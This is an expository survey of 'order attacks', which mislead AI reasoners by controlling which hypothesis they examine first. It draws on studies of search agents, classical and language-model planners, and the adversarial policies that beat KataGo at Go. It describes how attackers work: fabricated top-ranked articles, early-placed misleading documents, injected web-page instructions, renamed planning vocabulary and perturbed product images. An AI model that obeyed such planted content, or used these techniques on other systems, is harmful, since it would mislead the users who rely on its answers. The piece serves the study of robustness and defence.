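# Adversarial manipulation of the order in which AI reasoners consider hypotheses

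## How search order can decide a conclusion

An order attack is an attempt to change what an AI system concludes by changing which possible answer it examines first. If the system tends to stop once it finds a good enough answer, an attacker may succeed by getting it to consider a wrong one early, without hiding the correct answer or breaking into anything. Planning programs, theorem provers and software agents that search the web or shop for people can all have this weakness to some degree, because none of them can check every possibility.

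Here, a reasoner is any such system, and its hypotheses are the possible answers it weighs, which may be plans, proofs, explanations or products. The decoy is the wrong hypothesis that the attacker wants the reasoner to reach and accept first.

### Why a limited reasoner needs an order

In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In each of the two positions he tried, a selective procedure let him examine fewer than 100. Searching this way requires choosing which variations to examine and which to examine first.

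A search heuristic is a rule or learned score that decides what the reasoner examines next. Heuristics are usually rough and take little computation. A web agent, for example, may judge a page by its title and a line of preview text. Best-first search always examines the option its heuristic scores best. Breadth-first search uses no such score: it examines every option one step from the start, then every option two steps away, and so on. If each step opens ten possibilities, the third level holds a thousand options and the sixth a million, so breadth-first search soon requires a lot of computation. Best-first search can go directly to a deep answer when its heuristic is good, but anyone who can influence the scores can influence the order in which the reasoner examines options.

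A search also has an acceptance test and a stopping rule, which determine how it ends. The acceptance test is the check a hypothesis must pass before the reasoner adopts it, such as a proof checker or a minimum score. The stopping rule determines when the reasoner stops searching and answers. For example, the reasoner might stop at the first hypothesis that passes, or stop after ten searches and give the best answer so far.

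Many AI reasoners run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables them to answer questions and write code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on each output (by running a web search, for example) and puts the result into the next prompt. An agent's search order depends partly on the model, which picks the queries and links, and partly on outside influences, such as the search engine that ranks the results.

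Often nobody has written down an agent's stopping rule, and researchers have observed agents stopping both too early and too late. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, cites an earlier evaluation, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), by contrast, agents rarely decided to stop after judging a source useless. Small models that knew their budget mostly answered at the deadline, whether it came after 8 actions or 16. An attacker can exploit an agent that stops early by placing the decoy first, while for an agent that runs to a deadline, it may be enough to fill the time before the truth turns up.

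### Stopping at good enough

The idea of stopping at "good enough" goes back to Simon, who soon afterwards named it satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice". His example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. The seller accepts the first offer of at least $15,000, even if a much better one would have come a week later. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level. He also noted that when a chess player has several winning moves, an observer can hardly predict which one the player will choose without a theory of the order in which players examine moves. People who attack software can often predict its choice more easily, since they may be able to read its search heuristic or run a copy of it.

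Stopping early can be sensible. Simon worked out that the seller's best policy on any day is to accept an offer if it beats the average price they can expect by waiting. But the calculation takes the odds of future offers as given and doesn't account for someone arranging the offers so that a mediocre one arrives first.

A simple reasoner also cannot easily avoid being sensitive to presentation. In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant models a chooser as a simple machine and measures the complexity of a choice rule by the number of internal states the machine needs. He proves that every rule less complex than full utility maximisation shows framing effects, meaning that its choices can change with the presentation of the same options. The rules that best balance good choices with simplicity are forms of satisficing. As evidence that order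 affects human choosers too, Salant cites his work with Marc Meredith on local elections in California, where candidates listed first on the ballot won more often than would be expected if order made no difference.

### Three conditions and an example

An order attack in its plain form needs three things to hold together:

- The attacker can move the decoy forward in the search order, for instance by raising its heuristic score or its rank in a list.
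- The decoy passes the acceptance test.
- The reasoner stops before it compares the decoy with the truth.

Suppose a reasoner examines five hypotheses one at a time and stops at the first that scores at least 0.80 on its acceptance test. The true hypothesis would score 0.95, the decoy 0.82, and the other three 0.30, 0.55 and 0.40. Without interference, the reasoner would examine them in the order 0.30, 0.95, 0.55, 0.82, 0.40. It would reject the first and accept the second, which is the true hypothesis.

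Now the attacker moves the decoy to the front and changes nothing else, so the order is 0.82, 0.30, 0.95, 0.55, 0.40. The reasoner tests the decoy, sees it pass, and stops with the wrong answer. It never tests the true hypothesis, which is third and scores 0.95.

Whether this works depends on the stopping rule and on the bar, as a few variants show:

| Reasoner | Answer in the original order | Answer with the decoy in front |
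|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first score of 0.80 or more | true | decoy |
| Stops at the first score of 0.90 or more | true | true |
| Tests two hypotheses and takes the better | true | decoy |
| Tests all five and takes the best | true | true |

The reasoner that tests every hypothesis is immune to reordering, since the largest of five numbers is the same in any order. A higher bar also works here, but only because it happens to fall between 0.82 and 0.95, and a reasoner rarely knows in advance where such a gap lies. The two-test reasoner fails even though it compares hypotheses, because the true one is now third and never gets tested.

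The second condition can loosen too, because an attacker can use order to lower the reasoner's bar. Simon suggested that aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. If a reasoner lowers its bar by 0.02 after every failure, three worthless hypotheses at the front of the order lower the bar from 0.80 to 0.74, and a decoy that scores 0.75 now passes.

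### What order attacks are not

If the decoy had scored 0.97, the reasoner that tests everything would also have chosen it, whatever the order. The acceptance test would then have failed, and in an attack the usual cause of that is false evidence, such as fabricated figures, invented studies or fake reviews. Vassilev and colleagues describe a version in which an attacker plants documents in the collection a language model searches before it answers.

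Unlike order attacks, injected instructions bypass the weighing of hypotheses. A web page may contain text addressed to the agent, such as a command to recommend a certain shop, and the agent may obey it because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Other inputs only waste time. One example in the taxonomy is a hidden prompt that tells the model to carry out a long task before it replies. Vassilev and colleagues classify that as an attack on availability, whereas an order attack targets integrity, the correctness of the output.

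Real attacks combine falsehoods, wasted time and changes to the search order. A decoy usually contains some falsehood. Wasting a reasoner's time also becomes an order attack if the reasoner has to answer at a deadline and the true hypothesis was the next one it would have considered. So we can't conclude that order caused a wrong answer just because someone planted something.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) put 587 questions to six language-model agents that searched artificial webs containing 15,476 articles in all. In one condition, they placed a single fabricated article at the top of the first page of search results. The accuracy of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the truthful articles were still there and the agent had up to 100 rounds to look for them. The experiment doesn't show how much of this drop came from the article's position, because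 the false article was both added and ranked first. Separating the two effects would require a run with the same article further down, for example in tenth place, and Shah and Ozgur make no claim about lower ranks.

### The order-swap test

An order-swap test changes only the order of the same material and measures how the answer changes. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran one on search agents by swapping a right and a wrong document on the same results page. If a reasoner errs in both orders, the order did not mislead it, and false evidence or an injected instruction is the more likely cause. If it answers correctly when the right document comes first and incorrectly when the wrong one does, the order decided the answer. If it is right both times but takes longer in one order, the attacker has only slowed it down. A careful tester also checks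 that the material contains no commands, since an injected command might itself work better at the top of the page.

Language models add a complication: the same model may give two different answers to the same input. Some answers will therefore change after a swap for no reason to do with order. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, deal with this by running every order twice and subtracting:

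excess disagreement = disagreement between different orders − disagreement between repeats of the same order

For example, if runs in different orders disagree 30% of the time and repeated runs in the same order disagree 10% of the time, then order accounts for 20 percentage points of the disagreement.

Ren and colleagues gave their agents six documents one after another and let them search for more, running each question under eight delivery orders. When an agent had to decide after two documents whether to search and for what, the sets of documents it retrieved differed between orders by 11.6 to 23.8 points more than between repeats of the same order. When all six documents arrived before the first decision, this excess was small. The researchers also tried sorting the two early documents into a fixed order before the model read them, but on one set of questions the excess was 21.7 points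 with sorting and 21.6 without. So the effect came almost entirely from which documents the agent had when it made its decision, rather than how they were arranged on the page. This is an example of the third condition for an order attack occurring without an attacker.

These figures measure disagreement, not error. In a variant where the agent could search twice, early commitment made the retrieved evidence more sensitive to order but gave slightly better accuracy (43.6% against 40.9%). To measure harm, a swap test must also score the answers against the truth.

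When a reasoner compares two options side by side, swapping them and repeating the comparison can show how much their order affects the verdict. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies this test to language models that judge which of two responses is better, on a scale from +2 (the response in slot A is much better) to −2 (the response in slot B is much better). If q is the judge's preference for a given response and b is its preference for slot A, the verdict is q + b when that response is in slot A and −q + b after the swap. Half the difference between the two verdicts therefore gives q, and half their sum gives b. Verdicts of +2 and then 0 yield q = 1 and b = 1, which means the judge favours both the response and the slot. Verdicts of +1 and +1 yield q = 0 and b = 1, which means it favours only the slot. The method assumes the scale is evenly spaced, and it is inaccurate near the ends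 because a verdict that would otherwise be +3 is capped at +2. Of three judges examined this way, two slightly favoured slot B but still tracked quality, while for the third, Nemotron, the slot outweighed everything else.

Such leanings are common. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, showed eight language-model judges the same pairs of responses in both orders. A consistent judge should swap its A and B verdicts when the responses swap places. The judges failed to do so 31.40% of the time on average, and the best judge failed 24.36% of the time. But with a single run per order, those rates would include any run-to-run variation, which Ren and colleagues subtract.

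### What the attacker may know

How far an attacker can exploit search order depends on what they can predict about the reasoner. An attacker who knows nothing about it has to choose decoys in advance without knowing whether they will work, perhaps relying on habits that most reasoners share, such as starting at the top of a list. If the attacker knows the heuristic, they can run the same scoring rule themselves and adjust the decoy until it ranks first, as attackers of planning programs can.

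Randomised search, in which the order depends partly on chance, is meant to prevent an attacker from rehearsing the search in advance. But computers usually generate random choices from a starting number, called the seed, so an attacker who has both the program and the seed can predict every choice.

Then there is the adaptive attacker, who watches the reasoner's choices as they are made and responds to them. Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022), in *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model*, set out the possibilities for algorithms that process a long stream of data with little memory. In the weakest, "oblivious" setting, the stream may be as nasty as one likes, but the attacker fixed it beforehand. A black-box attacker sees each output and picks the next item accordingly. A white-box attacker sees the algorithm's whole internal state and all the random choices it has made so far. (Vassilev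 and colleagues use "white-box" more loosely, for full knowledge of the system, and "gray-box" for anything between that and almost none.)

In each round of the game that Ajtai and colleagues define, the attacker knows the algorithm's current state but moves before the algorithm draws fresh random bits, and sees those bits only afterwards. An attacker who holds the seed has an advantage over the attacker in this game, because the seed also determines future draws.

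## Planners whose heuristic the attacker knows

A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its input is the start, the goal, the available actions and the cost of each action. In a delivery problem, a parcel might start in San Francisco and need to reach New York, and the actions might be loading, flying and unloading a plane. Each action has preconditions (a plane can only load a parcel that is at the same airport) and effects. A plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

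A planning problem can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each situation, or state, and a link for each action. The planner builds this graph piece by piece, guided by a heuristic that estimates how far each state is from the goal. In route-finding, a common estimate is the straight-line distance. Many planners are free to download, so an attacker can often compute the same estimates.

### One graph and three searches

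Suppose there are two routes from the start S to the goal G:

- The decoy, S-X-G, costs 1 + 9 = 10.
- The good route, S-Y-Z-G, costs 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

The heuristic estimates the remaining cost as 1 from X, 3 from Y, 2 from Z and 0 at G. The estimates for Y and Z are exact, but the true cost from X is 9.

Greedy best-first search uses only these estimates. From S it can go to X or Y, and it picks X because 1 is less than 3. From X it reaches G and stops, returning the decoy at cost 10.

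Breadth-first search ignores the estimates and reaches G through X in two steps. The good route takes three steps, so this search also returns the decoy, at cost 10.

A third method, A* (pronounced "A-star"), also counts what the route has cost so far. It gives each state the score

f = g + h

where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is the heuristic's estimate of the rest. A* always examines the waiting state with the lowest f, and it stops only when that state is the goal.

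| Step | State examined | States now waiting, with f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | X: 1 + 1 = 2; Y: 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 2 | X | Y: 4; G through X: 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 3 | Y | Z: 2 + 2 = 4; G through X: 10 |
| 4 | Z | G through Z: 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 5 | G | none: A* returns the route at cost 4 |

A* also examined X first and had found a complete plan by step 2. Its stopping rule kept it from accepting that plan, because Y was still in the queue with a score of 4. The misleading estimate caused one wasted step.

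For greedy search, the same estimate determines which route is returned. If the heuristic had put X at 5 instead of 1, greedy search would have gone through Y and Z and returned the good route, even though the actual costs were unchanged. An attacker who knows the heuristic can therefore look for a costly route that it underestimates, such as a road that heads straight for the goal but is congested farther along. Against breadth-first search, the attacker needs a decoy with few steps.

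### What the A* guarantee requires

A* returns a cheapest plan provided that its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. (Costs must also not be negative, and versions of A* that never revisit a state need a slightly stronger condition, which this graph meets.)

To see why, suppose A* is about to accept a plan of cost 10 while a plan of cost 4 exists. Some state on the cost-4 plan must still be waiting to be examined. Its f is the true cost so far plus an estimate no higher than the true remaining cost, so its f is at most 4. A* would have examined that state before accepting the plan of cost 10.

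So an attacker can't change the answer by lowering the estimate for the decoy, but might by raising the estimate for the good route. If the heuristic's estimate for Y were above 9, Y's f would exceed 10 and A* would return the decoy. That takes an overestimate of more than 6, the difference in cost between the two routes. In general, if a heuristic never overestimates by more than some amount, the route A* returns costs at most that much more than the best route.

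Many planners give up the guarantee because A* can need a huge amount of memory. A common compromise is to multiply the heuristic by a weight, which makes the search greedier. On this graph, a weight of 2 still finds the good route. With a weight of 4, Y scores 1 + 12 = 13, so the planner accepts the decoy, which scores 10.

### Attackers who remove actions

Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Planning*, studied attackers who make a few actions unavailable, for instance by adding a wall to a maze. They defined five attackers, who differ in when they act and what they know:

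| Attacker | When they act | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, online | While the agent carries out its plan | Current state, goal, heuristic and the agent's next state |
| Heuristic-aware, online | While the agent carries out its plan | Current state, goal and heuristic |
| Black-box, online | While the agent carries out its plan | Current state and goal |
| Heuristic-aware, offline | Before planning | Start, goal and heuristic |
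| Black-box, offline | Before planning | Start and goal |

Finding the most damaging set of removals is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on every large problem. An attacker could try removing each action of the original plan in turn and replanning each time, but three removals from a 20-step plan would take thousands of runs.

Vie and colleagues' shortcut, the window-heuristic, reuses what the attacker learns from small problems. The attacker generates many easy problems, finds the most damaging removal in each by trial and error, and saves a small "window" around it. In a maze, the window is a block of three by three squares. In other planning problems, it is a run of four states and the three actions that link them. The attacker then looks for a matching window in the real problem, ignoring rotations and the names of objects, and makes the same removal there. An online attacker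 looks around the square that the agent should enter next. The heuristic-aware attacker guesses that this is the neighbour with the lowest estimate.

The researchers tested the online attackers on D* Lite, a route-finding algorithm that replans when the map changes. The table gives the share of 15-by-15 mazes that took more steps to solve or became unsolvable, and the average number of extra steps.

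| Online attacker | One wall | Two walls | Extra steps (one wall, two walls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 66.86% | 82.65% | 2.48, 4.62 |
| Heuristic-aware | 57.53% | 79.73% | 2.27, 4.44 |
| Black-box | 60.41% | 82.75% | 2.53, 5.48 |

The attacker who did not know the heuristic did slightly better than the one who did. This black-box attacker also came fairly close to the attacker who knew the agent's next move. Vie and colleagues attribute this to the agent having few possible moves, so that a black-box attacker often guesses the next one correctly. But the comparisons are not like for like, because the black-box attacker used a different distance measure from the agent's and a different set of windows (the 45 most frequent, against 231 for the others). Elsewhere the paper gives the black-box attacker's success rates as 56.52% and 78.98%, just below the heuristic-aware attacker's. Either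 way, knowing the heuristic made little difference. Knowing the agent's next move, rather than guessing it from the heuristic, raised the success rate by about nine percentage points when the attacker had one wall and about three when it had two.

The second target was Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner, which the researchers ran with a best-first search that does not guarantee an optimal plan. They tried only the black-box, offline attacker, which explored each problem with its own simpler planner, so it is unknown whether knowing Fast Downward's heuristic would have helped. By removing up to four actions, this attacker succeeded on 71% to 100% of the problems in six of seven domains, or families of problems. In some domains, removing three actions out of more than 500 left 70% of the problems with no solution. The attack worked less well on problems that split into independent sub-goals,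 because blocking one delivery, for example, doesn't affect the others.

### Whether order did the harm

Most of this damage probably had little to do with search order. Removing an action changes which plans exist, as well as which one the planner finds first. If an attacker deletes the link from Y to Z in the graph above, the decoy becomes the only plan, and A* correctly returns it at cost 10. Similarly, D* Lite used straight-line distance, which never overestimates the number of steps in a maze, so it should find a shortest path through whatever maze remains. Timing may have added to the damage, because an agent that has already walked towards a gap must turn back when a wall closes it. The results don't separate those wasted steps from the extra steps of the longer route.

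An attacker can even choose which plan becomes the best. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2022) describes someone who closes roads until the shortest route runs past their own toll booth. Even a perfect planner would take the toll road, because it is the shortest route left. Finding the cheapest set of closures is hard in theory but often feasible in practice. In *PATHATTACK* (2021), one version of the attack found it in over 98% of more than 20,000 experiments.

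Vie and colleagues' preliminary look at other planners suggested that vulnerability depends more on the problem instance than on the planning algorithm, though they left the full analysis for later. If search order were the main cause, we would expect planners that search differently to differ a lot in vulnerability.

One of their results does suggest that order matters. In a domain about processing data across a network of servers, removing six actions lowered the average cost of Fast Downward's plans by 7 units. Removing actions can't create new plans, so the planner must have missed these lower-cost plans before. Vie and colleagues' explanation is that the heuristic gives many states in this domain the same estimate, and the removals push the search into areas it had wrongly skipped. They add that the planner usually breaks such ties at random, so some of the difference may be ordinary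 variation between runs.

Vie and colleagues note that if the search is non-deterministic, an attacker who knows the heuristic may still mispredict the agent's next state, but they did not test how much protection this gives. They also warn that a less predictable plan may be less efficient, which is the outcome the attacker wants.

### The same plans in a different order

To isolate the effect of order, an experiment has to keep the set of valid plans the same. Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, tested 12 planners from a 2014 competition this way. For each of 13 domains, they wrote 50 versions of the file that describes the actions, changing only the order of its contents. A planner called Probe solved 104 of the 260 problems with the best order for each domain and 67 with the worst. In one domain, the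 number it solved fell from 15 out of 20 to 4.

The researchers' explanation is that the file's order decides ties. Several states often have the same best score, even in A*, and many programs then take whichever comes first or last. For A* with a sound heuristic, the order can change how long the search takes but not the cost of the plan it finds.

The order hardly affected some planners. Cedalion, which builds on Fast Downward, solved 144 or 145 problems whatever the order, possibly because Fast Downward sorts the actions alphabetically before it searches. Changing the file order would then have no effect, although an attacker who can rename actions might still influence the sorted list.

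An attacker can also add useless options. Vallati and Chrpa (2019), in *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines*, added an action that can never be part of a valid plan. In one domain, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the action made a ball vanish, so the robot could no longer reach its goal. They listed the action first because earlier work suggested that planners consider early actions more often. One planner then took 34 times as long on average in this domain, and all five planners tested solved fewer of the domain's problems within the five-minute limit. The plans they did find were not noticeably worse.

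According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Vemprala and Kapoor showed that an attacker can also choose states that make classical optimisation-based planners fail or compute for far too long.

Both of Vallati's experiments measured harm as lost time. Neither tested whether a planner facing a deadline would fall back on a decoy.

### Planners built on language models

More recent attacks target language models that write plans themselves. These planners often have no explicit heuristic for an attacker to copy, but the attacker may still be able to exploit patterns in how they plan.

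One such habit is relying on the meanings of words. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, renamed the actions, objects and facts in planning problems but left the problems otherwise unchanged. In one task, an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. The language model DeepSeek-R1 solved it 83% of the time with the original names, 73% with random English words and 14% with names from a model trained to cause failures. The trained model's names also cut the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not used in the training, from 93% to 16%.

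Renaming does not change which plans are valid for a conventional planner. DeepSeek-R1 could usually work out what the new names meant when the researchers asked it to, and on another task it planned well again after translating them back. So the attack disrupted its planning more than its understanding. But the attack only made the model fail and did not steer it to a plan the attacker chose, so it is closer to sabotage than to an order attack.

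Other agents have something like a heuristic. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked a web agent in which one language model proposes several actions and a scoring model, called a value function, picks among them. The attacker made tiny changes to a product picture so that image-captioning software would describe it in the attacker's words. Without the value function, the agent carried out the attacker's goal 31% of the time. A value function that saw clean captions reduced this to 26%, while one that saw the attacker's captions raised it to 38%. When the attack reached only the value function, it succeeded 8% of the time.

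This agent looked only one step ahead and scored all its candidate actions before choosing, so the attack corrupted the comparison and would have worked whatever order the agent considered the actions in. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) explains that in deeper searches, such as Monte Carlo tree search, the score also influences which branches the program explores. A corrupted score could then make the search miss the correct plan as well as promote a bad one.

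The clearest evidence about order comes from Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*. Their agents made a plan, consulted a tool, revised the plan in light of the result and repeated this over several rounds. The tasks included assessing financial products, and the attacker controlled one of the documents that the agent read. The researchers kept the misleading content the same and changed only when the agent received it:

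| When the agent received the content | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Before planning | 43.5% |
| After round one | 38.7% |
| After round two | 34.4% |
| After round three | 29.9% |

Placing the content first raised the attack's success rate by 13.6 percentage points. Extra time to take effect doesn't explain the increase, because every condition had the same number of feedback rounds after the content arrived. The attack still succeeded 29.9% of the time when the content came last, so much of its effect came from the content itself.

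The early advantage seems to come from the agent's own notes. When the researchers replaced earlier plans and feedback that supported the attacker's conclusion with neutral text, the attack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 27.2%. Feedback also corrected mistakes more often early on, reversing 46% of the misled plans in the first round, but only 13% of those remaining in the second and 7% in the third. The plans that remained misled may have been harder to correct, so the researchers also blocked the correction in one round at a time. Blocking it in the first round raised the attack's final success rate by about 30 percentage points, compared with 9 in the second and 4 in the third.

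How the agents searched for evidence affected the attack's success even more than timing did. The attack succeeded 18.3% of the time when a tool returned all the relevant evidence against the misleading content, compared with 43.5% when the agents chose what to look up. The evidence was available in both cases, but agents choosing their own lookups often did not retrieve it.

Zang and colleagues then built a stronger attack and varied what the attacker knew. As in the mazes, the attacker needed surprisingly little knowledge of the particular planner. An attacker who could query the target up to 50 times and see outlines of its plans succeeded 76.1% of the time, while one who had no access to the target and practised on a stand-in succeeded 72.0% of the time.

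## Go programs beaten by positions they search badly

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 points. A group of connected stones needs at least one empty point next to it, called a liberty. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a weak player that wins most of its games against KataGo. KataGo can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so these defeats could be order attacks, in which it examines other continuations first and doesn't reach the reply that refutes its move until it is too late. Or it may reach that reply in time but misjudge the resulting position.

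### How Monte Carlo tree search spends its visits

KataGo chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The program builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows a formula down the tree, move by move, until it comes to a position that is not in the tree yet.
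2. Expansion: it adds that position.
3. Evaluation: early programs played the game out from there, partly at random. KataGo uses a neural network's estimate instead.
4. Backup: it updates the average value of every position on the path.

Each pass is one visit. When the visits run out, the program favours the move that received the most of them.

The network produces two things for each position: a value, which estimates who will win, and a prior for each legal move, which is the probability that the move is the right one. In slightly simplified notation, the selection formula that Wang and colleagues give is

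score = V + α × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average value found so far below the move, P is its prior, N is the number of visits to all moves from this position, n is the number of visits to this move, and α is a constant. The program follows the move with the highest score. On the opponent's turns it does the same from the opponent's point of view. The second term is large for moves that the network proposes strongly or that the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows. In practice, most visits pile up on a few lines.

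Suppose KataGo is considering a move that loses to one particular reply. The network gives this refutation a prior of 0.01 and gives an ordinary reply 0.99. Every visit to the ordinary reply returns a value of 0.10 for the opponent. The refutation is really worth 1.00, but until its first visit the program assumes 0.10 for it too. With α = 1, the scores develop like this:

| Visits so far | Score of ordinary reply | Score of refutation | Next visit goes to |
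|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.110 | ordinary reply |
| 25 | 0.290 | 0.150 | ordinary reply |
| 99 | 0.1985 | 0.1995 | refutation |

The search first tries the refutation on the 100th visit. KataGo also lowers its value estimate for moves it hasn't tried, and a reduction of 0.10 would delay this first try to the 261st visit. If the refutation needs two such unlikely moves, with a forced reply in between, the delays multiply. Even without the reduction, only about one visit in a hundred goes to the first move, so the program needs roughly 10,000 visits to try the second.

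After the first visit, the course of the search depends on the network's value for the new position. If the network correctly returns 1.00, the next visits all go to the refutation, but it takes 80 of them before the average shows the opponent ahead, because the 99 earlier visits also count. If the network wrongly returns 0.10, the first visit changes nothing, and the program must search further down the line until it reaches a position that the network judges correctly.

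### Traps that sampling can miss

Since √N keeps growing, the search eventually visits every move and, with unlimited time, finds the best one, but this can take extremely long. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a proof by Coquelin and Munos that for UCT, an early version without network priors, the time needed can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) describes their example, in which the wrong first action gives better rewards near the start, drawing the search away from the right branch.

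Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) looked for similar problems in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. They defined a level-k trap as a position in which one player has just made a mistake and the other can now force a win in k moves. In about 12% of positions taken 47 moves into grandmaster games (counting each player's moves separately), the player whose turn it was had a move that led into a shallow trap. They thought such traps were very unlikely in Go, where players win by accumulating territory.

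They then compared UCT with minimax, a full-width search that examines every move to a fixed depth. A minimax search one level deeper than the trap always finds it. They let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed, on one board for each trap level. UCT scores a certain loss as −1, so the trap move should score close to −1.

| Trap level | UCT's value for its preferred move | UCT's value for the trap move |
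|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT scored losing moves almost the same as the move it ranked best. This may have been because it rarely visited the trap, so the researchers started the search inside the trap. Even with ten times as many positions as minimax needed, UCT usually missed the forced win at these levels. It was searching deeply enough but along the wrong lines, spending nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than five moves in the level-5 trap and nearly 95% on positions deeper than seven in the level-7 trap.

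A handful of chess positions is too few to measure how often this happens, and this version of UCT had no trained network to guide it. The follow-up *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) also defined "soft traps", in which the opponent can force a large advantage rather than an immediate win. Soft traps fit Go better, because losing one huge group can decide the game.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

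Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It also used tree search, with 600 visits per move. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it drew a move from KataGo's own network, in effect modelling KataGo as a player that doesn't search. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved, ending with the strongest network at 131,072 visits per move.

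The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo had 8 visits per move, and the attack no longer worked at 32 visits. A bad pass loses the game on the next move, so a small search finds the loss.

The researchers then blocked these early passes and trained a second attacker, which places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A human could easily save the ring, and one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the attacker. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as information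 travels round the ring, which would make the ring look very safe.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman above 128 visits. They ran the two largest searches on many parallel threads, which weakens KataGo at a given number of visits, so the last two win rates may be somewhat too high.

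### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with such rings. Five months later, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits. But after further training against the defended versions, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which works outwards from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers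 against each defended program:

| Defended program | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% |

All four attackers in the table capture rings. The defended programs coped well with attacks they had trained on, but lost again to small variations in the ring's shape or position that a human would hardly notice. For the first three programs, training the attacker took between 9% and 26% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that only plays itself may never learn to assess rings properly.

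Finding weaknesses may also become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the KataGo attack with MADRID, which needs no trained attacker to look for situations in which a game-playing program fails.

### Late refutation or wrong judgement

The plainest evidence for misjudgement is the attacker's 100% win rate against KataGo without search. Search order can't matter when there is no search.

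Changing a single stone provides a second piece of evidence. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues saw similar jumps in KataGo's network without search, and traced them partly to a few groups of units in one layer. Training on ring positions altered the same units.

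Further results suggest that the attack does not depend on the exact order in which KataGo examines moves. The attacker modelled KataGo as a player without search, so it could not anticipate that order, but it still won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. It also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from game records and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without computer help.

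Modelling the search helped the attacker somewhat. In five positions where the attacker had lost a winning position against KataGo at a million visits, it found the right move once it simulated KataGo's search as well as its network. The simulation needed between 10 and 100,000 visits, depending on the position.

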